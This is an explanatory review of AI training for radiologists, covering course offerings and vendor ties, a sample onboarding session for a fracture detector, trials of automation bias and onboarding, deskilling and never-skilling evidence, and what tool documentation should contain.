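RSNA's *Your residents need AI-focused radiology training* quotes the radiologist David Mendelson, who says that trainees need not be computer scientists but do need to understand the technology. Both camps could agree with that, so it does not settle how much to teach. A more useful criterion is whether a piece of theory would change what the learner does at work. Thresholds, prevalence and distribution shift meet this criterion for any reader. Knowing how software adjusts a network's weights rarely changes how a reader works, although a developer must know it. Purchasers need to know more than readers about designing a fair test, because they have to judge whether the maker's results are likely to hold in their own hospital.

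What each team member should be taught also depends on the tools. Vision–language models can draft a fluent sentence about a finding that is not in the image. A radiologist whose course covered only scores and thresholds would have no reason to expect this error.

### Courses in 2026, and who is behind them

RSNA sells the best-known American programme. It launched its foundational certificate in January 2022 (Murphy, *RSNA launches its first imaging AI certificate program*). According to RSNA's *Foundational AI Certificate Program (2026)* (2026), the current version opened on 15 July 2026 and has six self-paced modules built around cases and practical exercises. It costs $575 for standard members, $425 for members in training and $725 for non-members, and offers no continuing-education credit. RSNA also offers four other certificates. Its *AI Training & Education* describes an advanced course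 on model development, fairness and common pitfalls, and courses on emergency and chest imaging.

The UK's Royal College of Radiologists advertises, on its *Artificial intelligence (AI)* page, a course for radiologists and allied professionals that combines different forms of teaching and earns 12 continuing professional development credits. Agarwal, Maroo and colleagues note that participants pay for it themselves.

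Companies that make imaging tools are involved in several of the alternatives. The British Institute of Radiology, a charity for all the imaging professions, presented its AI Academy on 20 October 2026. Imaging Technology News' *British Institute of Radiology Debuts AI Academy* (2026) reports that the teaching is live and centred on clinical cases. Participants examine and question AI outputs with clinicians and industry specialists. The first industry collaborators are DeepHealth and Harrison.ai, which both sell imaging AI, and a DeepHealth product leader joined three radiologists on the opening panel.

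A month earlier, the British Institute of Radiology (2026) announced that its community would have access to HelloAI, more than 20 hours of free courses and webinars from GE HealthCare. By June 2026, GE HealthCare had 132 entries on the US regulator's list of AI-enabled devices, more than any other company. SABI, an American society for body imaging, offered a free online course in October 2025. Sponsors paid for it, and one of the hour-long lectures was a "vendor highlight".

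Company involvement can make a course free, and a maker's staff may know more than anyone else about how their product behaves. But they also have a commercial reason to choose cases in which it does well. A hospital can reduce that risk by having its own radiologists pick the cases, including some that the tool got wrong. Financial ties also exist outside company courses. The syllabus had no outside funding, but *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* discloses that several contributors have advised, held shares in or received research money from companies in the field.

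Whether any of these courses makes people better readers is a separate matter.

### From general knowledge to one tool

A general AI course might help a European hospital meet its legal duty to support AI literacy, but radiologists won't learn from it whether their department's fracture detector works on children. They can learn in a general course why lowering a threshold produces more false alarms, but they need training on the particular tool to learn where their department has set the threshold, who can change it and what the false alarms usually look like. The general knowledge stays useful when they change jobs, while the tool-specific knowledge has to be learned again for every new product, and partly again after a major update.

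If a hospital is about to introduce a fracture detector in its emergency department, an hour would be enough for a first training session with radiologists, reporting radiographers and the emergency doctors who act on X-rays before the formal report arrives.

The session could begin with the tool's intended use. The trainer shows ten real requests, and participants decide which ones the tool covers. If the tool is cleared only for adult limbs, participants should exclude a nine-year-old's wrist and a 70-year-old's spine. Radiographers also need to know which views the software requires.

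The training next covers the threshold, using numbers from the hospital's own shadow test. For example, the tool might have 92% sensitivity and 88% specificity at the chosen setting, and a quarter of the patients might have a fracture. Out of 1,000 patients, it would correctly flag 230 and wrongly flag 90, so about 72% of its flags would be right. It would also miss 20 fractures, so an unflagged patient would still have about a 1 in 34 chance of a fracture. Participants could then see the effect of a lower threshold. If sensitivity rose to 96% and specificity fell to 78%, the tool would miss only 10 fractures but raise 165 false alarms.

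The trainer then goes through known failures, showing an image of each. False alarms might include old healed fractures and the channels where blood vessels enter a bone. Misses might include fine cracks in the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. The actual list has to come from the maker's documents and the shadow test, because different products may fail on different images.

Practice should take up about half the hour. Participants write down their own opinion of each X-ray, look at the tool's output, give a final answer and learn at once whether it was correct. Twelve cases could look like this:

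| Cases | What the tool does | What participants practise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Gives the right answer on a straightforward image | Using the tool normally |
| 2 | Correctly marks a fracture that most readers miss | Accepting good advice |
| 2 | Marks a normal structure as a fracture | Rejecting a false alarm |
| 2 | Leaves a real fracture unmarked | Searching the whole image |
| 1 | Analyses a child's wrist, outside its intended use | Noticing that the result should not count |

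The trainer should explain that the tool makes far more mistakes in this set than it will at work, or participants may leave with too low an opinion of it. Recording both answers to every case shows how often each person switched from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Twelve cases are too few to grade anyone, but they can reveal a habit, such as never changing an answer.

In the last few minutes, participants learn whom to tell when something goes wrong. They need a name and a phone number that someone answers at night. A useful report gives the examination number, the software version, what the tool displayed and what the reader concluded. One missed fracture can wait for the next audit meeting, but staff should immediately call someone with the authority to switch the tool off if it misses several in a single shift or suddenly stops flagging any images from a scanner.

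## Does AI training improve how clinicians read?

Course evaluators often use a scale that starts with whether learners liked the course, moves on to what they learned and how they behave at work, and ends with whether patients are better off. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) applied one version of this scale, the Kirkpatrick–Barr model, to 27 studies of AI courses. The studies included about 2,160 learners, mostly doctors and medical students.

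| What the study measured | Studies (some appear in several rows) |
|---|---|
| Learners' reaction to the course | 19 |
| Attitudes, such as confidence or willingness to use AI | 21 |
| Knowledge or skill, on a test | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
| Changes in how an organisation delivers care | 0 |
| Benefit to patients | 0 |

The two studies of behaviour recorded learners going on to do AI research, start projects at work or take up internships and PhDs. Neither measured whether they read images better. None of the 27 studies was a randomised trial. Woods and colleagues ran their search in August 2024, so they did not cover the newest courses.

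Like research on AI courses, research on using digital technology to teach communication skills in medicine rarely measures effects on clinical practice or patients. Of the 121 studies in the 2026 review *Use of Digital Technology for Developing Communication Skills*, six measured behaviour in clinical practice and one measured patient outcomes.

### Satisfaction and confidence

Research on AI-RADS, a course for radiology residents at Dartmouth in the United States, shows what a typical evaluation can establish. Lindqwister, Hassanpour and colleagues (2023) describe two formats of the course in *AI-RADS*. The original ran for seven months, with seven one-hour lectures that each covered one machine-learning algorithm. Lectures began with a familiar problem, such as recommending films or filtering spam, then showed how the same idea could work in radiology. The algorithms ranged from k-nearest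 neighbours, which labels a new case by looking at the most similar past cases, to neural networks. Residents also met for journal clubs to discuss published research that used the method they had just learned.

Before and after each lecture, the residents rated from 1 to 10 how well they could describe four of its topics. Their ratings rose significantly for six of the seven lectures, and they gave the course 9.8 out of 10 for satisfaction. Woods and colleagues list 12 residents at the start and five at the last lecture, the only one without a significant gain (P = 0.07).

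The second format was a one-day online workshop with about six hours of teaching, open to residents from several hospitals. In the closing exercise, small groups received a description of a dataset, such as the features of a set of bone tumours, and chose an algorithm to analyse it. About 40 people attended. Eighteen residents completed a survey beforehand and ten completed it afterwards. The first group rated their experience with AI at 2.6 out of 10 on average. The ten who responded afterwards were significantly more confident that they understood AI and could assess new AI products, but their confidence in framing a research question did not rise significantly. They rated the workshop 4.0 out of 5, or 4.3 with one outlier excluded, which is the paper's headline figure.

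Because the surveys were anonymous, Lindqwister and colleagues could not match each resident's answers before and after, so the loss of eight people could change the average even if nobody learned anything. For example, if ten residents rated their understanding at 5 and eight rated it at 2, the average would be 3.7. If those eight left early, it would rise to 5. The evaluation also had no comparison group and did not test how residents read images with an AI tool. Lindqwister and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and planned to replace the self-ratings with quizzes.

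At seven months, the original AI-RADS was also far longer than most training available to radiologists. *Training opportunities of artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology* covered 100 programmes offered in 2019 and the first half of 2020, and 80% were short, stand-alone sessions. About 60% lasted less than an hour. Hands-on work usually meant writing code or training an algorithm, and few programmes let participants practise clinical work with a real AI tool. Only 7% named radiographers in their audience. Nearly half (47%) advertised with praise from past participants, so satisfaction is often the only result a prospective buyer sees.

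More recent reviews suggest that evaluation has not improved much. Li and colleagues note that most outcomes reported for radiology courses are satisfaction or self-rated confidence. For example, *A framework to integrate artificial intelligence training into radiology residency programs* reports that residents' confidence rose significantly after a three-day Dutch course, and that 75% said the content applied to their work.

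*Use of artificial intelligence in education and training of radiology* reports a more optimistic figure, with 25 of its 29 publications (about 86%) finding positive or improved educational outcomes. This is not a success rate for courses, because the 25 include a five-year plan from a paediatric radiology task force and a test of how well chatbots answer patients' questions, neither of which trained anyone. The 25 also include both AI-RADS papers, because of their self-ratings.

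### Tested knowledge

Tests are better evidence of understanding than self-ratings, because people can overestimate what they know. *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, a 2026 study of staff in radiation oncology (cancer treatment with radiation), developed a validated measure of AI knowledge. Staff did worst on technical terms and how models work internally, but generally did well on ideas about performance. Workshops appeared about as effective as formal degrees. This is mildly encouraging for busy departments, although people choose their own courses, and workshop participants may already know more than their colleagues.

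But clinicians can know about AI without reading well with it. The radiologists in the large chest X-ray experiment had passed a comprehension check on the tool, yet on average its advice did not improve their readings. Course content may be part of the reason. Of the courses Woods and colleagues reviewed, 48% covered AI's limitations and risks, about a third covered safe use in practice, and 7% had learners review existing tools. A resident could master technical material such as k-nearest neighbours without ever having to decide whether to trust a finding flagged by AI.

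### Trained doctors who received wrong advice

The most direct evidence on whether trained clinicians resist bad AI advice comes from outside radiology. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants were doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training, which is longer than most of the courses above. The training was also more relevant to spotting bad advice, because it covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

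Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 randomly chosen doctors. The other 22 received recommendations without errors. Three doctors who did not know the participants' groups scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence given for and against them, and the next steps proposed.

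| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% confidence interval −19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Only half of the second group's cases contained an error. If the errors affected only those cases, they lowered the reasoning score on each by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

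The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect doctors from bad advice. It had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. There was also no group that worked without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect help the second group missed rather than harm from the errors.

The figures also do not apply directly to radiology. These doctors read a case history and then a fluent recommendation based on the same text, without having to search an image. Overlooking an unmarked tumour is a different mistake from accepting a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The result is more relevant to radiologists who edit AI-drafted reports, where errors also appear in well-written text.

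Previous experience with AI does not seem to protect clinicians much from its errors. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that, on cases where the AI was inaccurate, clinicians with AI experience were right 64% of the time alone and 55% with the AI, compared with 65% and 55% for those without experience. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a modest benefit, and experience is not the same as training. Still, if clinicians learned to spot AI errors simply by working with AI, one would expect a clearly smaller drop in accuracy among those with experience.

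### Learning where one tool fails

Instead of general training, some researchers have tried onboarding, a short introduction to one tool's strengths and failures before anyone uses it. To learn what such an introduction should contain, Carrie Cai and her colleagues at Google interviewed 21 pathologists for *Hello AI* (2019), before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons behind individual predictions, the pathologists wanted to know the tool's general strengths and limitations, what its makers had designed it to do best, and whether it leaned towards more or less severe diagnoses. They compared this with what they know about a colleague they ask for a second opinion.

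*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team built an introduction to an AI tool and gave it to 20 pathologists, who graded prostate biopsies with and without the tool. Standard accuracy figures were of little use because the pathologists did not know how their own accuracy compared on the same kinds of case. The team found that general pathologists tended to mistake the lowest grade of cancer for the next one up, and that the tool was good at telling the two apart. The introductory slides therefore advised pathologists who were unsure between grade groups 1 and 2 to consider the tool's suggestion carefully if it was grade group 1.

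Only nine of the seventeen pathologists who gave feedback at the end of the study mentioned the rule, even though all of them had received a written refresher each week.

| Accuracy | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nine who recalled the rule | 71% | 78% |
| Eight who did not | 69% | 72% |

Pathologists who recalled the rule gained seven points from the tool, while the others gained three. Cai and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the results and caution that it does not establish cause. Pathologists who remember a slide may be more attentive to everything, including the AI's output. Hospitals may find it more useful to know about the forgetting, because it happened within weeks despite reminders.

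Experiments with lay people have tested onboarding more directly. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), online workers first made predictions on examples chosen to reveal an AI's weaknesses. About half of them worked out where it tended to fail, and their performance improved. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), people looked for traffic lights in road images. People and the AI each scored about 79% alone, but 77.2% together without onboarding. Accuracy was 5.4% higher among people who had onboarding, and they relied on the AI more often, so the benefit did not come from general suspicion of it. The same approach made no difference to accuracy on a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

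The contrast may exist because errors on images followed a pattern people could see, such as blur, while errors on the questions did not. If so, onboarding should work best for imaging tools that fail in recognisable ways. That is a reason for optimism about radiology, but a faint nodule is much harder to check by eye than a traffic light.

Radiology researchers already give readers this kind of introduction without testing it. In the 2026 study *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, 22 readers watched a ten-minute video from the tool's maker, then reviewed 100 mammograms shown with the AI's decision, the correct answer and the location of any cancer. The researchers chose this format to mimic what would happen in a clinic.

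### Warnings, practice and reading order

Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026) observe in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* that attempts to reduce over-reliance on AI have had mixed results, and that some increase it by implying that the AI suits the task better than it does. The results may be mixed partly because these attempts affect different steps in a reader's decision.

A warning makes people more cautious in general. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked participants to diagnose an invented disease from tissue images by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI helped them but made systematic errors. In the first of three experiments, with 175 university students, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than people who read that it was right 80% of the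 time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, and it made people less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they later worked alone. But in the third experiment, people who were warned and had the AI's help still made more errors than people who worked without it.

Participants could do that task well unaided, so a warning only had to make them look again. A radiologist who looks again at an unclear finding may still be unable to tell whether the AI is right. Suppose a fracture detector's flags are correct 72% of the time. If a warning leads a reader to reject ten more flags but doesn't help them choose which, they will on average reject about seven correct flags and three false ones.

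Practice with feedback aims to help readers choose which of an AI tool's flags to accept. A reader who has seen the tool mark several growth plates as fractures can reject that kind of flag and keep accepting the others. This works only if the tool's errors follow a pattern, the practice cases include that pattern, and the reader remembers it months later. Teachers have begun to add practice to lectures. For example, *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a pilot in which second-year medical students heard about AI's limits and then used a chatbot built for the exercise.

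Changing the reading order requires no new knowledge. If the software hides its marks until the reader has recorded an opinion, the reader can't use a lack of marks as a reason to skip the search. The department also gets a record of who changed their mind. However, a reader who was right may still defer to the AI after seeing its marks. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, saw the AI's output and could then revise their answers. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence rating, the main reason was trust in the AI, which suggests reassurance more than a second look at the images.

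Reading the image before consulting the AI also takes longer, and the order may not always matter. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own view.

A department can also change what the tool displays. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* tested a tool that withheld its output when it was uncertain. On cases the AI got wrong, withholding the output raised clinicians' accuracy from 53% to 62%, almost the 63% they achieved without the AI. It also led to more false negatives.

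### A trial that would settle the question

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned radiologists or radiographers to AI training and then measured how they respond to wrong AI output. In November 2026, Li and colleagues listed training readers to override AI as a proposal without a randomised evaluation. There is even less evidence for ultrasound, where Elnaeem notes that no comparable experiment has given sonographers deliberately wrong AI suggestions during live scanning.

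Some studies come close to testing whether AI training improves how clinicians read. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with 12 planted AI errors in three of the sessions. They varied working conditions, such as whether the AI's result would stay on record, but did not vary training. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed AI feedback on bone X-rays to student and qualified radiographers. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. The two groups differed in professional experience, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of AI training.

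A decisive trial could use a fracture detector that none of the readers has used before, and assign them at random to three groups:

| Group | Training |
|---|---|
| Usual introduction | The maker's video and manual, then 100 practice X-rays with the correct diagnosis but no AI output |
| Warning | The same, plus a clear statement of how often the tool is wrong |
| Practice with feedback | The same video, manual and X-rays, but with the AI's output shown, including its typical errors |

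All three groups see the same practice X-rays because reading 100 X-rays with answers might make anyone better at finding fractures. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of ordinary practice for the effect of AI training.

The test would use 100 new X-rays. The tool would be right on 80, including 20 that most readers get wrong alone. It would raise a false alarm on ten and miss a fracture on ten. Half of these errors should be of kinds covered in the readers' training and half should be new, to show whether readers learned to catch a few specific errors or gained a more general skill. Each reader would read the set with and without AI, at least four weeks apart, and half would start with AI so that the order could not explain the result. Some of the reading should be done under a time limit, since Aubreville found that pathologists relied on AI more under time pressure.

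Evaluations of AI training should measure both how often readers reach the right answer when the tool is wrong and how often a correct suggestion leads them to fix their own mistake. Both are needed because the same change can improve one and worsen the other. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that when a chatbot's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors adopted correct recommendations more often (77%, up from 34%) but resisted wrong ones far less often (35%, down from 92%). Training should count as a success only if readers resist more wrong advice and still benefit as much from correct advice.

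The trial could be run with about 210 readers, slightly fewer than the 227 radiologists who took part in the chest X-ray experiment. Suppose readers with the usual introduction are right on half of the 20 X-rays where the tool is wrong, and practice with feedback raises that to 60%. If readers' underlying ability varies with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about 55 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting 70 for each of the three groups would allow for dropouts.

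Readers should take the test within two weeks of training and again, with new cases, after six and twelve months. The later tests would show whether skills fade, as they did for the pathologists who forgot their rule within weeks. Li and colleagues propose a similar interval for this check. At a minute per X-ray, the tests would take each reader about ten hours over the year. Between tests, the hospitals could record how often each reader overrules the tool at work and check those decisions against later scans.

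Benefit to patients would be much harder to demonstrate. Suppose that eight in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease, that the tool marks 90% of the cancers, and that readers find 90% of those it marks. If training raised readers' detection of the unmarked cancers from 40% to 60%, they would find one extra cancer for every 6,250 women screened. A trial would need about four million women in each group to detect that reliably, even before allowing for differences between readers. Unnecessary recalls are a more realistic target because they are much more common. By the same calculation, a trial could distinguish a recall rate of 5% from one of 4% with fewer than 7,000 women per group.

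## Do trainees who learn with AI still learn to read without it?

Courses about AI assume that trainees can already read images. A resident who knows that a fracture detector tends to mark growth plates as fractures must still be able to recognise a growth plate, and to find the real fractures that the tool misses. Elnaeem sees the same problem in ultrasound, where trainees who learn anatomy and measurement only with AI's help may never become good enough to notice its mistakes.

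Deskilling means losing a skill one used to have. *AI as Teammate* (2026) uses "never-skilling" for the failure to develop a skill because AI did the work during training. Deskilling should show up as a decline in a doctor's unaided results over time. A resident who never learned to find faint nodules would show no such decline, so a hospital would have to compare that resident with others who trained without AI. *AI as Teammate* reports that, as of August 2026, there was no direct evidence of never-skilling in clinical trainees. Few studies have used methods that could detect it.

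### Help while the tool is on

*Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of AI in cancer diagnosis, distinguishes how well people perform with AI from how well they perform after losing access to it, and only the second shows what they have learned.

Many encouraging results come from tests in which trainees could still use the AI. In *Brain MRI Deep Learning and Bayesian Inference System Augments Radiology Resident Performance*, radiologists interpreted brain scans with and without a system that chose among 50 possible diagnoses. Trainees were right 55% of the time with it and 30% without it, while specialists did not improve. Shaw, Henning and Webster (2025) took this to imply that the system had educational value in their review of 42 studies, *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*. But the 25-point gap measures how much the system helped trainees while they were using it. The experiment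 did not test whether they read better unaided afterward.

*Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* summarises a 2023 French study in which eight residents read chest X-rays, half of them with detection software for part of the study. Those with the software found 53% of the abnormalities, compared with 43% for the others, and their specificity was also higher (94% against 90%). When everyone went back to reading without it, the advantage disappeared. With only eight residents, the study could have missed a small lasting benefit, but it gives no sign that using the software taught them anything.

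AI assistance can raise readers' accuracy much faster than studying cases does. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, and their accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. AI assistance then immediately raised it to 75.8%.

### Students tested after losing the tool

In two randomised trials, medical students practised with AI and were then tested without it. *Artificial intelligence-based education assists medical students’ interpretation of hip fracture* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in Taiwan in which students looked for hip fractures. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Chest X-Ray Disease Prediction System* (Dao, Harmouch and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial in Canada in which students identified the main finding on chest X-rays.

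| | Hip fractures | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 30 | 32 |
| X-rays read with AI | 100 | 15 |
| Question | Fracture or no fracture | Which of 12 findings |
| Tool's accuracy | 91% | 60% |
| Final unaided score, AI group | 84.9% | 76.7% |
| Final unaided score, other group | 78.7% | 78.3% |

All the students in the hip trial began with an unaided test of 100 X-rays. A week later, the AI group read another 100, on which the software highlighted likely fractures with a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the algorithm. After one more week, their unaided accuracy was 9.2 percentage points higher than at the start, while the other group had gained 2.8. The AI group had scored 88.9% with the heatmaps, and they kept about 70% of that improvement without them. However, they had read 100 more X-rays than the other group, so some of their gain may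 have come from the extra practice.

Dao and colleagues found no significant difference between their groups. Shaw and colleagues point to the number of practice cases and the difficulty of the task as possible reasons. The hip students saw about 50 fractures with the heatmap, all in the same part of the body. The chest students had 15 X-rays to cover 12 possible answers.

The chest tool was also poorly suited to teaching, since it scored 60% on the practice X-rays and students working without it scored 69%. Both groups received the correct answers with explanations as soon as they finished practising, so the students without AI were also taught well. With 16 students in each group, the trial could also have missed a benefit as large as the one in the hip trial.

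An accurate tool can apparently teach a narrow task, at least for a week. Li and colleagues describe a small breast ultrasound trial that fits that pattern. It had twelve residents in three groups. On the final test, the group that studied alone averaged 38 points, the group that used computer-aided diagnosis averaged 52, and the group taught by an expert averaged 54.

### Residents who changed their minds

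Residents mostly use AI during routine work, where it isn't designed to teach them. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* gives some idea of how it influences them. Ten Romanian residents rated 223 breasts on mammograms without AI. Four weeks later, they reviewed their ratings with a commercial tool's output on the screen. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings (9.7%) and only their level of confidence in another 325.

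| Reason the resident gave | Changed the category | Changed only their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI showed an overlooked finding | 36.6% | 5.5% |
| Trusted AI over own judgement | 32.4% | 83.4% |
| Other or unclear | 31.0% | 11.1% |

Of the changed categories, 60.6% moved closer to the rating that two experts had agreed on, and 37.0% moved further away. The clearest improvement was in breasts that the experts considered suspicious enough to make a biopsy likely, where residents gave a similarly high rating to 82.3% with AI, up from 72.0%. Across all readings, though, exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, while the share of readings in which residents rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 rose from 70.0% to 81.3%. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so a second look alone might have produced some of these changes.

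A resident who changes a rating after seeing a finding they overlooked can look for that kind of finding next time, but one who simply defers to the AI's score learns little about the image. Residents changed their ratings most often when they were unsure. They changed 27.0% of the ratings they had given a confidence of 2, and 3.6% of those they had given a 5. They probably have the most to learn from these uncertain cases, but the study ended without another unaided test, so it can't show whether they learned from them.

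*Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) also did not test whether residents' unaided scoring got better or worse after they had used AI. Eight Italian residents scored lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays, and when AI was optional they asked for it in 70% of cases. Their errors fell with AI, and they generally resisted its scores when these were badly wrong, which the researchers counted as protection against deskilling.

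### Fewer growths found without AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it (Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. The endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of the 648 later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

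*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the main objections. One is that the patients differed before and after. The later group included more men (45% against 38%), but men are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference should have raised the detection rate. Unrecorded differences are more worrying. Zhou notes that it is unclear whether chance alone decided which later patients were examined without AI. If staff tended to use AI for patients who seemed likely to have polyps, the patients examined without it would have had fewer polyps to find.

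The researchers also did not report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while removing the camera. Endoscopists who had started to hurry this inspection would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. This drop of about a fifth is in line with the main result but was not statistically significant (P = 0.071). The lack of significance is weak evidence against a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most dangerous, stayed the same.

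In a reply to several letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as hypothesis-generating. They also suggest that if using AI weakens unaided detection, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI may overestimate its benefit.

No comparable study of radiologists seems to exist. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 for direct evidence of skill loss after exposure to AI and found only the Polish study. Its endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, so even if the effect is real, it is a loss of skills they already had. The study doesn't show what happens to people who learn with AI from the start.

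### Ways to protect unaided skill

Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, recommends that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment, so that they compare their reasoning with the tool's instead of following it. The best support comes from *Borrowed or kept?*, a writing experiment. Twenty minutes after a session with AI, people who had followed instructions to adopt its output reasoned worse on their own than people who had never used it, but people who had to commit to a position before consulting it did not. Nobody appears to have tested whether answering first protects image reading over months or years. It also doesn't guarantee that trainees will learn from the tool. In the chest X-ray trial, 93.3% of the students with AI said that they had formed their own answer first, yet they gained no measurable advantage.

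AI-free periods would give doctors regular practice without the tool. A letter about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025), suggests including these periods in routine work or simulation and recording performance with and without AI separately. No trials seem to have tested whether such periods preserve skill or how much practice would be enough. Old cases with known diagnoses would suit residents well, because residents would get immediate feedback and no patient would lose the benefit of the tool.

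Teachers can also use cases in which the AI was wrong or inconsistent. *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course* reports a randomised trial of a short course on thyroid ultrasound. Residents studied how an AI's output changed from one view to another while a teacher guided their reasoning. Immediately after the course, they interpreted scans more accurately than the comparison group, but the trial did not establish that they were still more accurate four weeks later. It also could not separate the effect of studying the AI's inconsistencies from the effect of the teaching.

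Teachers seem to matter in other courses too. In *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training*, first-year residents scored highest when they used the chatbot and then discussed its answers with faculty. The trial measured only short-term exam results.

Residents can also fail to learn a disease because they never see a patient with it. Imaging Technology News' *Study Shows AI Tool Can Help Identify Training Gaps for Radiology Residents* (2026) describes a study led by NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, in which AI tracked the diseases each resident saw and suggested teaching cases to fill the gaps. The AI did this with more than 90% accuracy, and residents saw a wider range of disease without seeing fewer real patients. The reported benefits do not include better reading. A department could extend the idea by also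 tracking which of those cases each resident read before looking at the AI's output.

### Skills that radiologists could let go

Radiologists do not need to keep every skill they have now. Wu points out that CT and MRI made some skills for reading ordinary X-rays less important, and sees little reason for radiologists to keep doing repetitive tasks that AI does reliably. Van de Sande and colleagues describe the change as "skill reallocation". For instance, an endoscopist who spends less effort spotting polyps might take more care to expose the whole bowel lining.

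The radiologist Saurabh Jha went further in a 2026 debate covered by RSNA. He argued that reading chest X-rays no longer requires radiology training because doctors have stopped using them for diagnosis and AI can interpret them on its own. Of respondents, 31.6% sided with Jha. The large chest X-ray experiment gives some support to his claim about AI's ability, since the tool outperformed most of the radiologists.

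Whether doctors can safely lose a skill depends on who is supposed to catch the machine's errors. Most doctors can't count blood cells under a microscope as reliably as a laboratory analyser, and they don't need to, because laboratory staff regularly test the analyser on samples with known values. Radiologists could likewise stop measuring nodules by hand if someone routinely checked the software's measurements. But if a department relies on the radiologist who signs each report to catch the cancers its AI misses, that radiologist must remain able to find them.

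If AI read chest X-rays without a radiologist, most radiologists would have less need to be able to read them unaided. The hospital would need another way to find missed disease, such as comparing the AI's reports with later scans and diagnoses. It would also need some people who could take over when the software failed or a patient fell outside its intended use. Wu adds that some hospitals will have little or no AI, so radiologists should be able to work safely without it.

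Training programmes have to decide years in advance what to teach. A doctor who starts the usual five years of UK radiology training in 2026 will finish in 2031, and may then work with tools that nobody has yet tested. Dropping manual measurement from the curriculum would be a fairly small risk, because a qualified radiologist could learn it later. Recognising disease takes thousands of cases to learn, so it would be much harder to pick up after training.

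## What should a tool's documentation say, and how much do makers publish?

Even radiologists who read X-rays well without help need documents to find out whether a tool's maker tested it on children or on images from the brand of scanner their hospital uses. Clinicians may come across four kinds of document.

The instructions for use are the manual a maker must supply with a device. For AI imaging tools on the US market, they describe the tool's purpose, functions and screens, and give the results of standalone testing, in which the software analyses a set of images without a human reader. The instructions do not always reach the people who read the images. Wald (2023), writing as chair of the American College of Radiology's informatics commission, noted that the staff who install a tool often receive the instructions and file them.

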